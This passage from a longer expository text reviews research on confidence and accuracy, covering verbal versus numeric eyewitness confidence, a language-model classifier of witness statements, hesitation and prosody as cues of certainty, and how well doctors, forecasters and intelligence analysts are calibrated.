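Courts are also starting to consider what happens between the lineup and the trial. In 2024 the New Jersey Supreme Court extended the *Henderson* safeguards to the sessions in which prosecutors prepare witnesses, and set out a framework for showing witnesses photographs before trial (Ankney, *New Jersey Supreme Court Announces Extension of Eyewitness Identification Safeguards of Henderson*). In 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review the case of a Texas death row prisoner who argued that investigative hypnosis, which Texas has since barred in criminal cases, had influenced the eyewitness testimony against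 him (Law360, *Justices Decline Review In Texas Hypnosis Death Row Case*).

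## Confidence in words compared with confidence in numbers

Most researchers ask witnesses for their confidence as a number, but police usually ask for it in words. In 1999 the US Department of Justice advised investigators to have witnesses state their certainty in their own words, and officers often discourage numbers. One reason, according to Greenspan and Loftus (2024) in *Interpreting eyewitness confidence*, is that anything below 100 percent can suggest reasonable doubt to a jury. "I'm pretty sure it's him" avoids that problem, but someone then has to judge how much confidence it expresses. Friends and chatbots seldom give percentages either, so it matters whether ordinary wording is as good a guide to accuracy as a number.

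Witnesses phrase their confidence in many ways. Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024), in *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence*, studied confidence statements from 1,099 people who had picked someone from a lineup. They counted 781 different responses, which they reduced to 132 distinct statements. About a third of the people gave a number such as "80%", even though they were asked to express their confidence in their own words.

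### How well words predict accuracy

Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses' Identifications of Criminal Suspects* describes a 2021 experiment in which Laura Smalarz, Yueran Yang and Gary Wells compared verbal and numeric confidence directly. They showed 4,795 people a video of a mock crime, under conditions that made the culprit easier or harder to remember, and then a lineup with or without the culprit. A separate group of 456 people translated the witnesses' verbal statements into percentages. These translations predicted accuracy about as well as the witnesses' own numbers, whether witnesses picked someone or rejected the lineup, and whether their memories were good or poor.

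Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, also found that confidence predicted accuracy equally well whether people expressed it on a numeric scale, on a verbal scale or in their own words. They randomly assigned 634 people to one of these methods, and each person attempted 16 lineups. They still saw a case for scales, because someone has to interpret a witness's own words before anyone can act on them.

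Researchers disagree about how many levels a confidence scale needs. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements*, tested scales with 3, 6, 21 and 101 points and found that ratings on the finer scales predicted accuracy better. Tekin and colleagues found that even two levels were enough to identify highly accurate witnesses. They showed 825 people videos of laptop thefts. After each lineup, some chose between "not sure at all" and "absolutely sure", while others could also choose "somewhat sure" or "very sure". Confident identifications of a suspect were about equally accurate on both scales, and adding a number to each label made no difference.

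Both findings can be right, because Tekin and colleagues looked mainly at accuracy near the top of the scale, whereas a finer scale also separates witnesses whom a coarse one would group together. In their study, the choice of labels greatly changed what people said. Among people who correctly picked the thief, 122 of 195 said they were "absolutely sure" when the only alternative was "not sure at all", but only 21 of 211 did when there were four options.

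The looser use of "absolutely sure" did little harm to suspect-identification accuracy, which was about 91 percent with two options and 94 percent with four. But that measure leaves out picks of fillers, which made up most of the mistakes. When those picks count as errors, "absolutely sure" picks were right only 53 percent of the time with two options and 66 percent with four, though the second figure is based on only 32 picks.

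### What the wording adds

A witness's words may also contain information that their numeric confidence rating leaves out. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, trained a computer program to predict accuracy from witnesses' statements. The wording helped to predict accuracy even when numeric ratings and response times were available. It was more informative from people who were good at recognising faces.

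Some of that extra information may have come from the reasons witnesses gave, which police don't usually collect. Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024), in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, point out that the statements in that study included justifications as well as expressions of confidence, and that the program counted individual words. It could therefore have learned from a phrase like "I remember his eyes" as well as from "fairly sure".

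Greenspan and colleagues built a classifier to predict, from a witness's words, what number the witness would give for their confidence. They started with RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of English text, and trained it further on statements from witnesses who had also given a number. The classifier sorts statements into low confidence (0 to 25 percent), medium (26 to 74) and high (75 to 100).

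In a test on 4,541 witnesses from four other studies, the classifier put 71 percent in the same confidence category as their own numerical ratings did. When it only had to separate high confidence from everything else, it matched the ratings of 83 percent. These figures measure how well the classifier recovered what witnesses meant, not how often the witnesses identified the right person.

No classifier could score 100 percent, because one witness might use "pretty confident" to mean 80 percent sure and another to mean 60 percent. In the largest of the four datasets, these differences limited any method to about 85 percent, and the classifier scored 73 percent. In the smallest, with 118 witnesses, the limit was 97.5 percent, probably because fewer people used identical words.

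The classifier's categories were nearly as useful as witnesses' own numbers for predicting accuracy. In the two largest datasets, where confidence was a good guide to accuracy, the accuracy expected from the classifier's category was always within 8 percentage points of the accuracy at the matching level of numeric confidence. Accuracy varied by more than 40 points between levels. The numbers still added some information in those datasets. Greenspan and colleagues used only witnesses who had picked someone from a lineup containing the culprit, so their results don't show how well the classifier would flag a confident identification of an innocent suspect.

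The classifier gives a probability for each category, and Greenspan and colleagues used these to measure how vague a statement is. They call the measure confidence entropy:

confidence entropy = −[p(low) × log₂ p(low) + p(medium) × log₂ p(medium) + p(high) × log₂ p(high)]

The entropy of the classifier's probabilities for high, medium and low confidence is zero when one category has a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum of about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. One witness said "It is him for sure" and claimed to be "100% confident". The classifier gave high confidence a probability of 99 percent, for an entropy of 0.10. Another witness recognised nobody but thought it "absolutely possible" that the culprit was there. The classifier gave that statement probabilities of 20 percent for high, 42 percent for medium and 37 percent for low, for an entropy of 1.52.

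Among high-confidence identifications, the vaguer statements were less often right. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that entropy reflects how well witnesses feel they can assess their own accuracy. A simpler explanation is that "high" covers everything from 75 to 100 percent, and a witness who is 76 percent sure probably speaks more vaguely than one who is 100 percent sure. If so, entropy should add little to the prediction of accuracy once the witness's exact number is known. When Greenspan and colleagues controlled for that number, entropy predicted accuracy in only one of two datasets, where it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

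### Classifiers after feedback

Confirming feedback inflates witnesses' confidence whether they report it in words, numbers or both. *In your own words, how certain are you?* (Kenchel, Greenspan and colleagues, 2021) reports this result from three studies with 1,396 people.

Grabman (2022), in *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, found that classifiers judged witnesses' accuracy at least as well as human evaluators did, but tended to overestimate it when witnesses had received feedback. This is probably because praise leads more mistaken witnesses to say things like "I'm positive", and a classifier that has only their words can't distinguish them from witnesses who were positive from the start.

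Greenspan and colleagues suggest that, even many years after a lineup, police or lawyers could run their classifier on a recording of the witness's statement. This could be useful in old cases because the classifier would have no information about the suspect or the verdict. But the statement must have been recorded before anyone commented on the witness's choice.

### Reasons and decision time

When Jennifer Thompson picked Ronald Cotton from the live lineup, she said, "This looks the most like him." That is a relative judgement, a comparison with the other men in the lineup. A witness who says "That's the man I saw" is making an absolute judgement, comparing one face with a memory.

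Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025), in *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, trained a classifier on the reasons witnesses gave for their lineup decisions. It appeared to detect that accurate witnesses tended to use absolute language and inaccurate ones relative language. The researchers also looked at confidence and at decision time, the time a witness takes to choose someone or reject the lineup. Each of the three measures helped to predict accuracy independently of the others, and all three together predicted it best.

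Decision time seems to predict accuracy less reliably than confidence does. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* reports an experiment in which decision time predicted accuracy less well than confidence when witnesses picked someone, and did not predict it when they rejected the lineup. Ayala and colleagues, however, did find decision time useful for rejections. Both studies support giving more weight to an identification that is confident and quick.

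The reasons people give can also help identify accurate memories of other things. In *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time* (2025), Gamoran, Raz Groman and colleagues asked 421 people to recall lists of words after either 90 seconds or a day, and to explain why they thought each word had been on the list. People recalled fewer words after a day, but the reasons they gave were just as detailed and remained a fairly reliable sign of accuracy.

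It is less clear that people can learn to use these clues by watching a witness. In *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*, the people running the lineups rated their own confidence in each witness's decision. When the witness had picked someone, these ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.30. Halfway through the study, the people running the lineups had a 15-minute briefing on decision time and on absolute and relative judgements. The correlation was 0.25 before the briefing (23 witnesses) and 0.32 after it (32 witnesses), but with groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

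### How readers interpret the same phrase

In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the phrase.

An organisation can try to prevent readers from misinterpreting words like "likely" by defining them numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. When David Budescu and his colleagues tested sentences from the panel's reports, readers tended to give numbers closer to 50 percent than these definitions allow. Their numbers were closer to the definitions when the sentence included the numerical range next to the word.

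Witnesses and police have no agreed definitions for phrases such as "I am fairly certain". Greenspan and Loftus asked online participants to translate witnesses' statements of this kind into percentages. The table shows some results from one of their studies, which had 66 participants.

| Phrase | Average translation | Standard deviation | Readers who gave 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely certain | 89% | 16 | 77% |
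| Almost totally certain | 82% | 15 | 65% |
| Very certain | 81% | 12 | 59% |
| Quite certain | 71% | 15 | 35% |
| Fairly certain | 57% | 19 | 12% |
| Slightly certain | 44% | 21 | 5% |

On average, stronger phrases got higher numbers, but individual readers differed widely. A reader one standard deviation below the average would take "fairly certain" to mean 38 percent, and a reader one standard deviation above would take it to mean 76 percent. People also disagreed about which phrases were stronger. Half thought "very certain" showed more certainty than "almost totally certain", while about a quarter thought the opposite.

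Careless answers probably account for some of the disagreement. In another of the studies, about a fifth of the 146 participants gave "not at all confident" a rating of 80 percent or more, and about the same share rated "slightly confident" and "moderately confident" that high. Some may have taken "not at all confident" to mean that the witness was certain the man was not the culprit, but that is unlikely to explain the high ratings for the other two phrases.

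The other answers available to a witness affect readers as well as the witness. When "very confident" appeared as a witness's own words, readers took it to mean 86 percent on average, and 79 percent of them put it at 80 percent or higher. When it was the second-highest option on a five-point scale, below "extremely confident", the average fell to 78 percent, and only 43 percent of readers put it at 80 percent or higher.

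Readers also use what they know about an event to interpret a phrase describing its probability. Thomas Wallsten and his colleagues showed in 1986 that people give the same phrase a higher number when the event is common. In a lineup, a witness can sound more or less confident to a listener who knows whether the witness picked the suspect or a filler. An officer who already believes the suspect is guilty may therefore hear more certainty in "I think that's him" than a stranger would.

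A witness's stated reason can mislead a reader about the witness's confidence, even when it contains useful information. In 2015 Chad Dodson and David Dobolyi described the featural justification effect. When a witness explains their confidence by mentioning a visible feature, as in "I remember his bushy eyebrows", readers are more likely to misjudge that confidence, and tend to underestimate it. A reader may notice that other men in the lineup also have bushy eyebrows and wonder how the witness could be certain.

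Even without such reasons, participants in Smalarz and colleagues' experiments tended to think witnesses were less confident than the witnesses' own numbers indicated. They did so even when they saw only a short summary with no hesitations. Hearing a recording did not make them better at judging accuracy than reading a transcript, although *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* reports that witnesses speak faster and pause less when they are right. Participants underestimated the confidence of accurate and inaccurate witnesses by similar amounts, so their estimates could still distinguish the two groups.

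A cut-off for high confidence is harder to set with words. Witnesses who rated their confidence at 80 percent or more used phrases ranging from "absolutely" down to "somewhat" confident. Researchers who code statements by hand have to decide which phrases count as high confidence. In its study of real showups, *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* put "probably the person" at the same level as "very confident", one step below "definitely the person". Another team could reasonably have put "probably the person" and "very confident" at different levels.

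Words can therefore predict accuracy well across thousands of witnesses but still be a poor way to tell one officer how sure one witness is. Misreadings weaken the link between confidence and accuracy in a large study, but stronger phrases still tend to come from more accurate witnesses. When an officer misreads a single witness, the mistake may decide what happens next in the case. If two officers read "almost totally certain" as the people in the table did, there is about a 46 percent chance that they will disagree on whether it means at least 80 percent.

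Asking more officers would give a steadier average, but it wouldn't show whether this witness means 60 percent or 80 percent by "fairly certain." The simplest remedy is to write down the witness's exact words and then ask for a number. Few witnesses are likely to object. When Greenspan and Loftus asked people to imagine they had seen a robbery and picked someone from a lineup, 69 percent said they would rather give their confidence as a number.

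## Hedges, hesitation and delay in conversation

A written record of a witness's exact words leaves out how she said them. She might say "It's him" at once, or after four seconds, an "um" and a glance at the ceiling. In conversation, listeners routinely notice response latency (the time between a question and the start of the answer) and disfluencies (interruptions such as "uh", "um", a repeated word or a restart). They also notice hedges and a voice that rises at the end, as though the speaker were asking a question. These signs match how sure a speaker feels fairly closely, but they are a weaker guide to whether the speaker is right.

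### The feeling-of-knowing method

To find out what hesitation reveals, researchers need to measure separately how sure the speaker felt. Most adapt a method from Hart (1965), *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. People first try to answer a set of questions, then rate their feeling of knowing for each one. Finally, they take a multiple-choice test on the same questions, which shows whether the feeling was justified.

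In Hart's two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the ratings predicted fairly accurately which forgotten answers people would recognise. Later researchers repeated the test with material such as names of entertainers, definitions of words and capitals of countries. According to Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the ratings were usually more accurate than guessing but well short of perfect.

In 1993 the psychologists V. L. Smith and Herbert Clark used the method to study conversation. They asked 25 students, one at a time, 40 factual questions with one-word answers and recorded the replies. When students had a weaker feeling of knowing, they answered more slowly and with more hedges, "uh"s, "um"s and rising intonation. They also did worse on the recognition test.

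When students had no answer to give, the pattern reversed, and they said "I don't know" faster the weaker their feeling of knowing was. Someone who has never heard of a place can stop searching their memory at once, while someone who half remembers it keeps trying. So although a slow answer suggests doubt, a speaker who is slow to say "I don't know" might still recognize the answer in a list.

In this version of the method, people rate their feeling of knowing after answering aloud, when they already know whether an answer came to mind and how hard it was to recall. For questions they answered, the rating is close to ordinary confidence in the answer, and it may partly reflect their memory of struggling to recall it.

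### Faces as well as voices

Smith and Clark studied only what people said and how they sounded. In *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech*, Krahmer and Swerts (2005) also filmed their participants. They put 40 questions to 20 adults and 30 easier ones, such as "How much is a dozen?", to 21 children aged seven or eight. The experimenter sat behind a screen so that participants could not pick up the right answer from her face. Afterwards the participants rated their feeling of knowing and took a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Krahmer and Swerts converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

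Four coders, who did not see the ratings, marked each reply for six cues. One was a "funny face", an exaggerated expression such as wide eyes with the corners of the mouth pulled down. The table shows the adults' average feeling of knowing for replies with and without each cue.

| Cue | Answers with the cue | Answers without it | "I don't know" with the cue | "I don't know" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
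| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| "Uh" or "um" | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Rising intonation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Smile | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Funny face | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

For answers, every difference except the one for smiling was statistically reliable. For "I don't know", only delay and fillers ("uh" and "um") made a reliable difference, and in the opposite direction, as Smith and Clark had found. The more of these cues an adult showed while answering, the lower their feeling of knowing, with an average correlation of −0.41.

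The children judged their own knowledge about as well as the adults did. Their average rating was 0.96 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, compared with 0.94 and 0.70 for adults. But they showed their doubts less. Delay was as good a sign of doubt in children as in adults, but "uh" and "um" had no reliable link with the children's ratings. Some children took more than 30 seconds to answer without explaining the delay. The adults rarely took more than 10 seconds, and when they did, they nearly always showed they were still searching. Krahmer and Swerts think children of that age worry less about how they come across.

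### What listeners pick up

Listeners use delay and intonation to judge how well a speaker knows an answer. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played recorded replies to people and asked them to make this judgment. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or ended on a rising tone, but higher ratings to "I don't know" when it came late. The ratings changed in the same way when Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that the same reply followed a delay of one second or five, so listeners were reacting at least partly to the delay itself. Filling the pause with "uh" or "um" lowered the ratings of answers further.

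Krahmer and Swerts played film clips of the answers, with sound, to 80 new people, half adults and half children of seven or eight. Each person rated how certain the speaker seemed in 30 clips, again from 0 (very uncertain) to 1 (very certain). Half the clips came from speakers with a strong feeling of knowing and half from speakers with a weak one.

| Who judged whom | Strong feeling of knowing | Weak feeling of knowing | Gap |
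|---|---|---|---|
| Adults judging adults | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Adults judging children | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Children judging adults | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Children judging children | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Judgments were most accurate when adults judged other adults' confidence. Both adults and children found children harder to judge, which fits the finding that children show fewer signs of uncertainty. The gap of 0.47 probably overstates how well listeners do in everyday conversation, because Krahmer and Swerts used only clips from the extremes of each speaker's ratings.

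The judges were also estimating how sure the speaker was, not whether the answer was right. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2012), who study survey interviews, cite this research as evidence that observers can judge a speaker's confidence from "um"s, repairs, eyebrow movements and averted eyes. A listener who wants a correct answer also needs to know how well the speaker's confidence predicts accuracy.

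### Symptoms and signals

A hesitation can be a symptom, which is an involuntary by-product of difficulty, or a signal that the speaker produces for the listener. The same "um" could be either, since a speaker may be unable to help it or may be letting the listener know that they are still thinking.

Biologists call a signal honest when it reliably goes with the quality it advertises, whatever the signaller's intentions. A deep croak is an honest signal of size in toads if small toads can't produce one. A signal can also stay honest because faking it does the faker more harm than good, as it may when a speaker loses people's trust by overclaiming. A symptom nobody can control is reliable without any such penalty, but once people can suppress or imitate it, listeners need some other reason to rely on it.

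Several findings suggest that hesitation is at least partly a symptom. Krahmer and Swerts describe a Dutch radio quiz in which contestants had to answer questions about their own lives without saying "uh" or "um". Most found this hard to keep up for long and typically did not notice when they failed. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 people who answered questions facing the experimenter with 25 who spoke to an experimenter behind a curtain. The two groups were about equally disfluent. If people hesitated mainly for the listener's benefit, being seen might have made a difference, although both groups knew someone was listening.

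Like adults, the children took longer to answer when they were less sure, but their use of "uh" and "um" did not vary with their confidence. This suggests that the delay itself is a symptom of doubt, while filling it is something people learn to do for others. Krahmer and Swerts suggest that adults also have a motive for sounding unsure, because it saves face if their answer turns out to be wrong.

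### Whether "uh" and "um" are words

The psychologist Willem Levelt considered "uh" only a symptom of trouble in speaking. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argued that "uh" and "um" are English words, like "oh" and "well". In their account, speakers say "uh" to announce a delay they expect to be short, and "um" to announce one they expect to be longer.

In Clark and Fox Tree's account, "uh" and "um" announce a delay, and listeners infer doubt by asking why the speaker needs to announce one at that moment. After a factual question, the most likely reason is that the speaker is still searching for the answer. In one of the conversations they studied, a man who was asked about rates of pay stalled twice before saying, "I ought to know this, I think it's about one fifty an hour." In another, a woman leaving an interview said that she now had to see "the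 uh", which was a request for help rather than an expression of doubt about a claim, and the interviewer supplied the name of the post.

Most of the evidence comes from recordings of 50 British conversations. The speakers, who did not know they were being recorded, said "uh" or "um" 3,904 times. A further delay followed "um" 61 percent of the time and "uh" 29 percent of the time. The difference was similar in answering machine messages, where nobody could interrupt, which counts against the older idea that people say "um" mainly to keep their turn.

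In Smith and Clark's quiz, students who said "um" took an average of 8.83 seconds to reach their answer, compared with 2.65 seconds for those who said "uh" and 2.23 seconds for those who said neither. While still searching for an answer, they apparently had some idea of how long the search would take. Clark and Fox Tree found that speakers run "uh" into the word before it, as in "thee-yuh" for "the uh". Speakers who do this have to change the vowel of "the" before they reach the "uh", so they must already have planned to say it.

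Critics have disputed both the timing and the claim about planning. In 2005 O'Connell and Kowal found that, in interviews with Hillary Clinton, most instances of both "uh" and "um" were not followed by silence. Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, replied that the filler is itself a delay, and that "um" takes longer to say than "uh". When they reanalysed the Clinton data, the silences averaged 420 milliseconds after "um" and 340 after "uh". The difference was statistically reliable, but 80 milliseconds is too little to tell a listener much about any one pause.

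Corley and Stewart objected in 2008 that, although listeners are sensitive to fillers, there is little evidence that speakers produce them on purpose. Clark and Fox Tree answered that experiments on listeners cannot settle this, because listeners could react the same way to a symptom as to a word. They are right about that, and "thee-yuh" is good evidence of planning. It is weaker evidence that listeners hear "uh" and "um" as two words with different meanings, and Brennan and Williams found little difference in how people responded to them.

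In *Some other uhms*, Schegloff (2010) writes that it is still controversial whether "uh(m)" is a word, and draws attention to its other uses in conversation. For example, people hesitate before turning down an invitation, though they already know they aren't coming. A reader of Clark and Fox Tree's reply described saying "uh" before reading out a credit card number, to warn the other person that the digits were coming.

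Why a speaker needed time matters more to a listener judging an answer than whether "um" is a word. Even a speaker who uses "um" as Clark and Fox Tree propose announces only a delay, which may have nothing to do with doubt.

### From felt confidence to accuracy

Suppose hesitation is related to accuracy only because unsure speakers hesitate and unsure speakers are more often wrong. If both relationships are roughly linear, then

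correlation of hesitation with accuracy = correlation of hesitation with felt confidence × correlation of felt confidence with accuracy

Krahmer and Swerts found −0.41 for the first correlation on the right-hand side. Using 0.41 for the second, the average among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup, gives a product of about −0.17. The adults in the film study got 82 percent of their answers right. With a correlation of −0.17, the more fluent half of such answers would be right about 88 percent of the time and the more hesitant half about 75 percent. The difference is useful, but a listener who rejected every hesitant answer would discard three right answers for each wrong one.

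Yılmaz and colleagues measured the link directly. They asked 50 Turkish speakers 40 hard general-knowledge questions, such as how many eyes bees have. Participants first rated their feeling of knowing, then saw four possible answers and thought aloud before choosing one. They then rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 4. They answered about 42 percent of the questions correctly.

Coders measured disfluency by counting "uh"s and "um"s, repetitions, corrections and silences of more than a fifth of a second. When people were more disfluent, they were slightly less confident afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in disfluency went with a fall of 0.08 points in confidence. Disfluency did not reliably predict accuracy. The best estimate is that the same increase went with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, but the data are compatible with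 anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about one.

Disfluency did not predict the feeling of knowing either, which seems to contradict the earlier experiments. Much of this is probably because Smith and Clark's method collects the ratings after people have answered, whereas Yılmaz and colleagues collected them before anyone had begun to think aloud or seen the options. Hesitation can hardly reflect a doubt that arises later, when someone notices that two of the four options look equally good. Hearing themselves stumble may also make people less sure.

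In the same study, the more people gestured with their hands while answering, the more confident they were afterward, but those answers were no more likely to be right. A listener who took gesturing as a sign of knowledge would be detecting only the speaker's confidence.

### Traces of accuracy in the voice

A voice might also contain information about accuracy that the speaker is not aware of. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021) tested this in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody* by recording 40 people alone, with no listener to impress or warn. A made-up word such as "bazin" flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds before a pattern covered it. Participants then saw two words, such as "bazin" and "bizan", said aloud the one they thought had appeared, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

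Goupil and Aucouturier analyzed 9,033 usable replies and found that confidence and accuracy were related to partly different features of speech. Pitch tended to rise and then fall over the word when people were confident, and to fall and then rise when they were unsure. Pitch early in the word was related to both confidence and accuracy, but pitch at the end was related only to confidence. Right answers were slightly louder than wrong ones, even when Goupil and Aucouturier accounted for confidence.

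They then trained a computer program to classify the replies by pitch, loudness and duration, using sets in which guessing would be right half the time. The program correctly classified replies as confident or unsure about 56 percent of the time, and as right or wrong about 55 percent of the time. It was best at telling right replies from wrong ones when speakers had answered with full confidence, succeeding 60 percent of the time. Among less confident replies, it did little or no better than guessing.

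The 60 percent is interesting because it comes from cases where speakers' own reports help least. All of these speakers said they were fully confident, but their voices still differed a little depending on whether they were right. However, the program used recordings that Goupil and Aucouturier had adjusted for the speaker's usual voice and for the word itself, and a stranger who hears one answer can't make either adjustment. They leave open whether human listeners can detect these differences at all.

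The recordings also show that the patterns don't depend on an audience. Goupil and Aucouturier call them natural signs, which are symptoms in the sense used here. They add that people can deliberately control their voices, so the finding doesn't rule out faking a confident tone.

### When delay misleads

Observers need experience of a task to infer someone else's confidence from response time. Goupil and Aucouturier cite two studies, Koriat and Ackerman (2010) and Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012), in which this ability depended on whether the observers had done the task themselves.

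If a man takes eight seconds to multiply 17 by 24, someone who has just tried the problem knows that this is about how long it takes to work out, and that an answer after one second would probably have been a guess. An observer who has never tried it might trust the fast answer more. If he were asked for the capital of France, eight seconds would be a bad sign. The relationship between delay and accuracy also changes when people are under pressure to be quick, because they can then gain accuracy by slowing down. In Goupil and Aucouturier's task, people took longer to pronounce the word when they were confident, whereas earlier researchers had found that confident people speak faster.

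Familiarity can also produce fast answers without knowledge. In *What determines initial feeling of knowing* (1992), experimenters varied how often people had seen parts of a problem independently of whether they knew its answer. People's early feeling of knowing depended more on how often they had seen the parts than on whether they knew the answer. This fits Koriat's account and explains how the brother can say "Sydney" at once, without an "um" or a raised eyebrow.

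### Other reasons for hesitating

Yılmaz and colleagues cite an average of about six disfluencies per hundred words for English speakers, so a single "uh" is weak evidence of anything. They list several causes of disfluency that have little to do with whether a claim is true. People hesitate before rare, unpredictable or ambiguous words, and when they talk about unfamiliar topics. Hesitation on an unfamiliar topic can be somewhat informative, since people know less about such topics, but even an expert may stumble the first time she explains her work to a lay audience.

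People hesitate more in a second language, even when they are sure of what they are saying. A Finnish doctor working in English may be certain of a diagnosis but still pause before "gallbladder" and restart the sentence, which she would not have done in Finnish. A patient who compares her with a fluent colleague will think she is less certain than she is.

Comparing speakers by how much they hesitate is risky even when they share a language. The correlations that Krahmer and Swerts reported compare each speaker's hesitant answers with that speaker's fluent ones. Across the 50 people in Yılmaz and colleagues' study, those who were more disfluent overall were hardly less accurate (a correlation of −0.09) and no less confident (−0.02). With so few people, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the results favour judging a hesitation against the speaker's own habits, which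 a sibling may know but a stranger doesn't. Nobody can make that judgement from a chatbot's text, because it contains no audible hesitations.

Speakers can also control how confident they sound. Someone who wants to persuade can speak louder and let his pitch fall at the end of a sentence whether or not he believes what he is saying, and a speaker can add an "um" to an answer he is sure of in order to seem modest. Both weaken the link between how confident speakers sound and how confident they feel, and listeners have little basis for judging whether a speaker is doing this if they don't know what he stands to gain.

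Listeners may take a speaker's doubt as a sign of dishonesty. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) used a computer to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and speed of made-up words. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs. In one session they chose the version that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the one that sounded more dishonest. The vocal patterns that drove the two sets of choices were very similar. A falling pitch, for example, made a speaker sound both more certain and more honest.

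Listeners' judgements of a speaker's certainty and honesty may both rest on signs of mental effort, which a person may show when searching for an answer or when inventing one. In a follow-up experiment, listeners learned about the speakers' possible motives for deceiving them. This did not change how they judged certainty, but it led them to disagree about honesty. Some apparently reasoned that a liar would take care to sound sure. A witness who hesitates because she is trying to be accurate may therefore strike one juror as careful and another as a liar.

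## When experts' confidence can be trusted

A listener who doesn't know a speaker's habits may go by the speaker's job instead. Doctors and lawyers usually know their fields well, but professions differ greatly in how well their members judge how often they are right. Weather forecasters are very good at this, while lawyers with more than ten years of practice are about as overconfident as those with less.

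### Professions with good calibration

American weather forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed probability forecasts of rain and of daily high and low temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both.

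Bridge players make similar forecasts. Two pairs bid against each other, and the winning pair commits to taking a certain number of tricks. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players, after the bidding and before the play, how likely the winning pair was to take that many tricks. Experts were very well calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

Intelligence analysts seem to have a harder job, because they predict what governments and armed groups will do. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division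 then established what had happened.

In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent. The area under the curve was 0.94, close to a perfect 1. Their Brier score splits into the same three parts as Ruth's did:

0.240 (base uncertainty) + 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074

An analyst who gave every event the same probability, as Colin did with his quiz answers, could have had no calibration error but would still have had a Brier score of 0.240, more than three times as bad as the real analysts' score. The real analysts' forecasts were slightly miscalibrated but far more informative.

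Most of their miscalibration was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often.

Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. When they included these and scored them as partly right, partly wrong or unknown, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they converted 2,013 forecasts worded with terms such as "likely" into numbers. Those forecasts also showed very good calibration and discrimination, again with some underconfidence.

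### Professions with poor calibration

Doctors do less well. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study), doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance that patients with possible pneumonia had the disease. But they were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should count, and they seemed to correctly use information about how common pneumonia was.

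In 2013 Ashley Meyer and her colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. They revealed each case in stages, from the patient's history to the decisive test. The doctors correctly diagnosed 55 percent of the easier cases and 6 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. This is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect. Such overconfidence could also harm patients, because the more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. Ordinary cases are probably less misleading than the two harder ones, so the gap between confidence and accuracy may be smaller in a typical clinic.

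More recent studies of clinicians have had mixed results. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), accuracy on the seven cases ranged from 35 to 70 percent, while average confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10. Participants' confidence was 6.3 on the case they most often got wrong.

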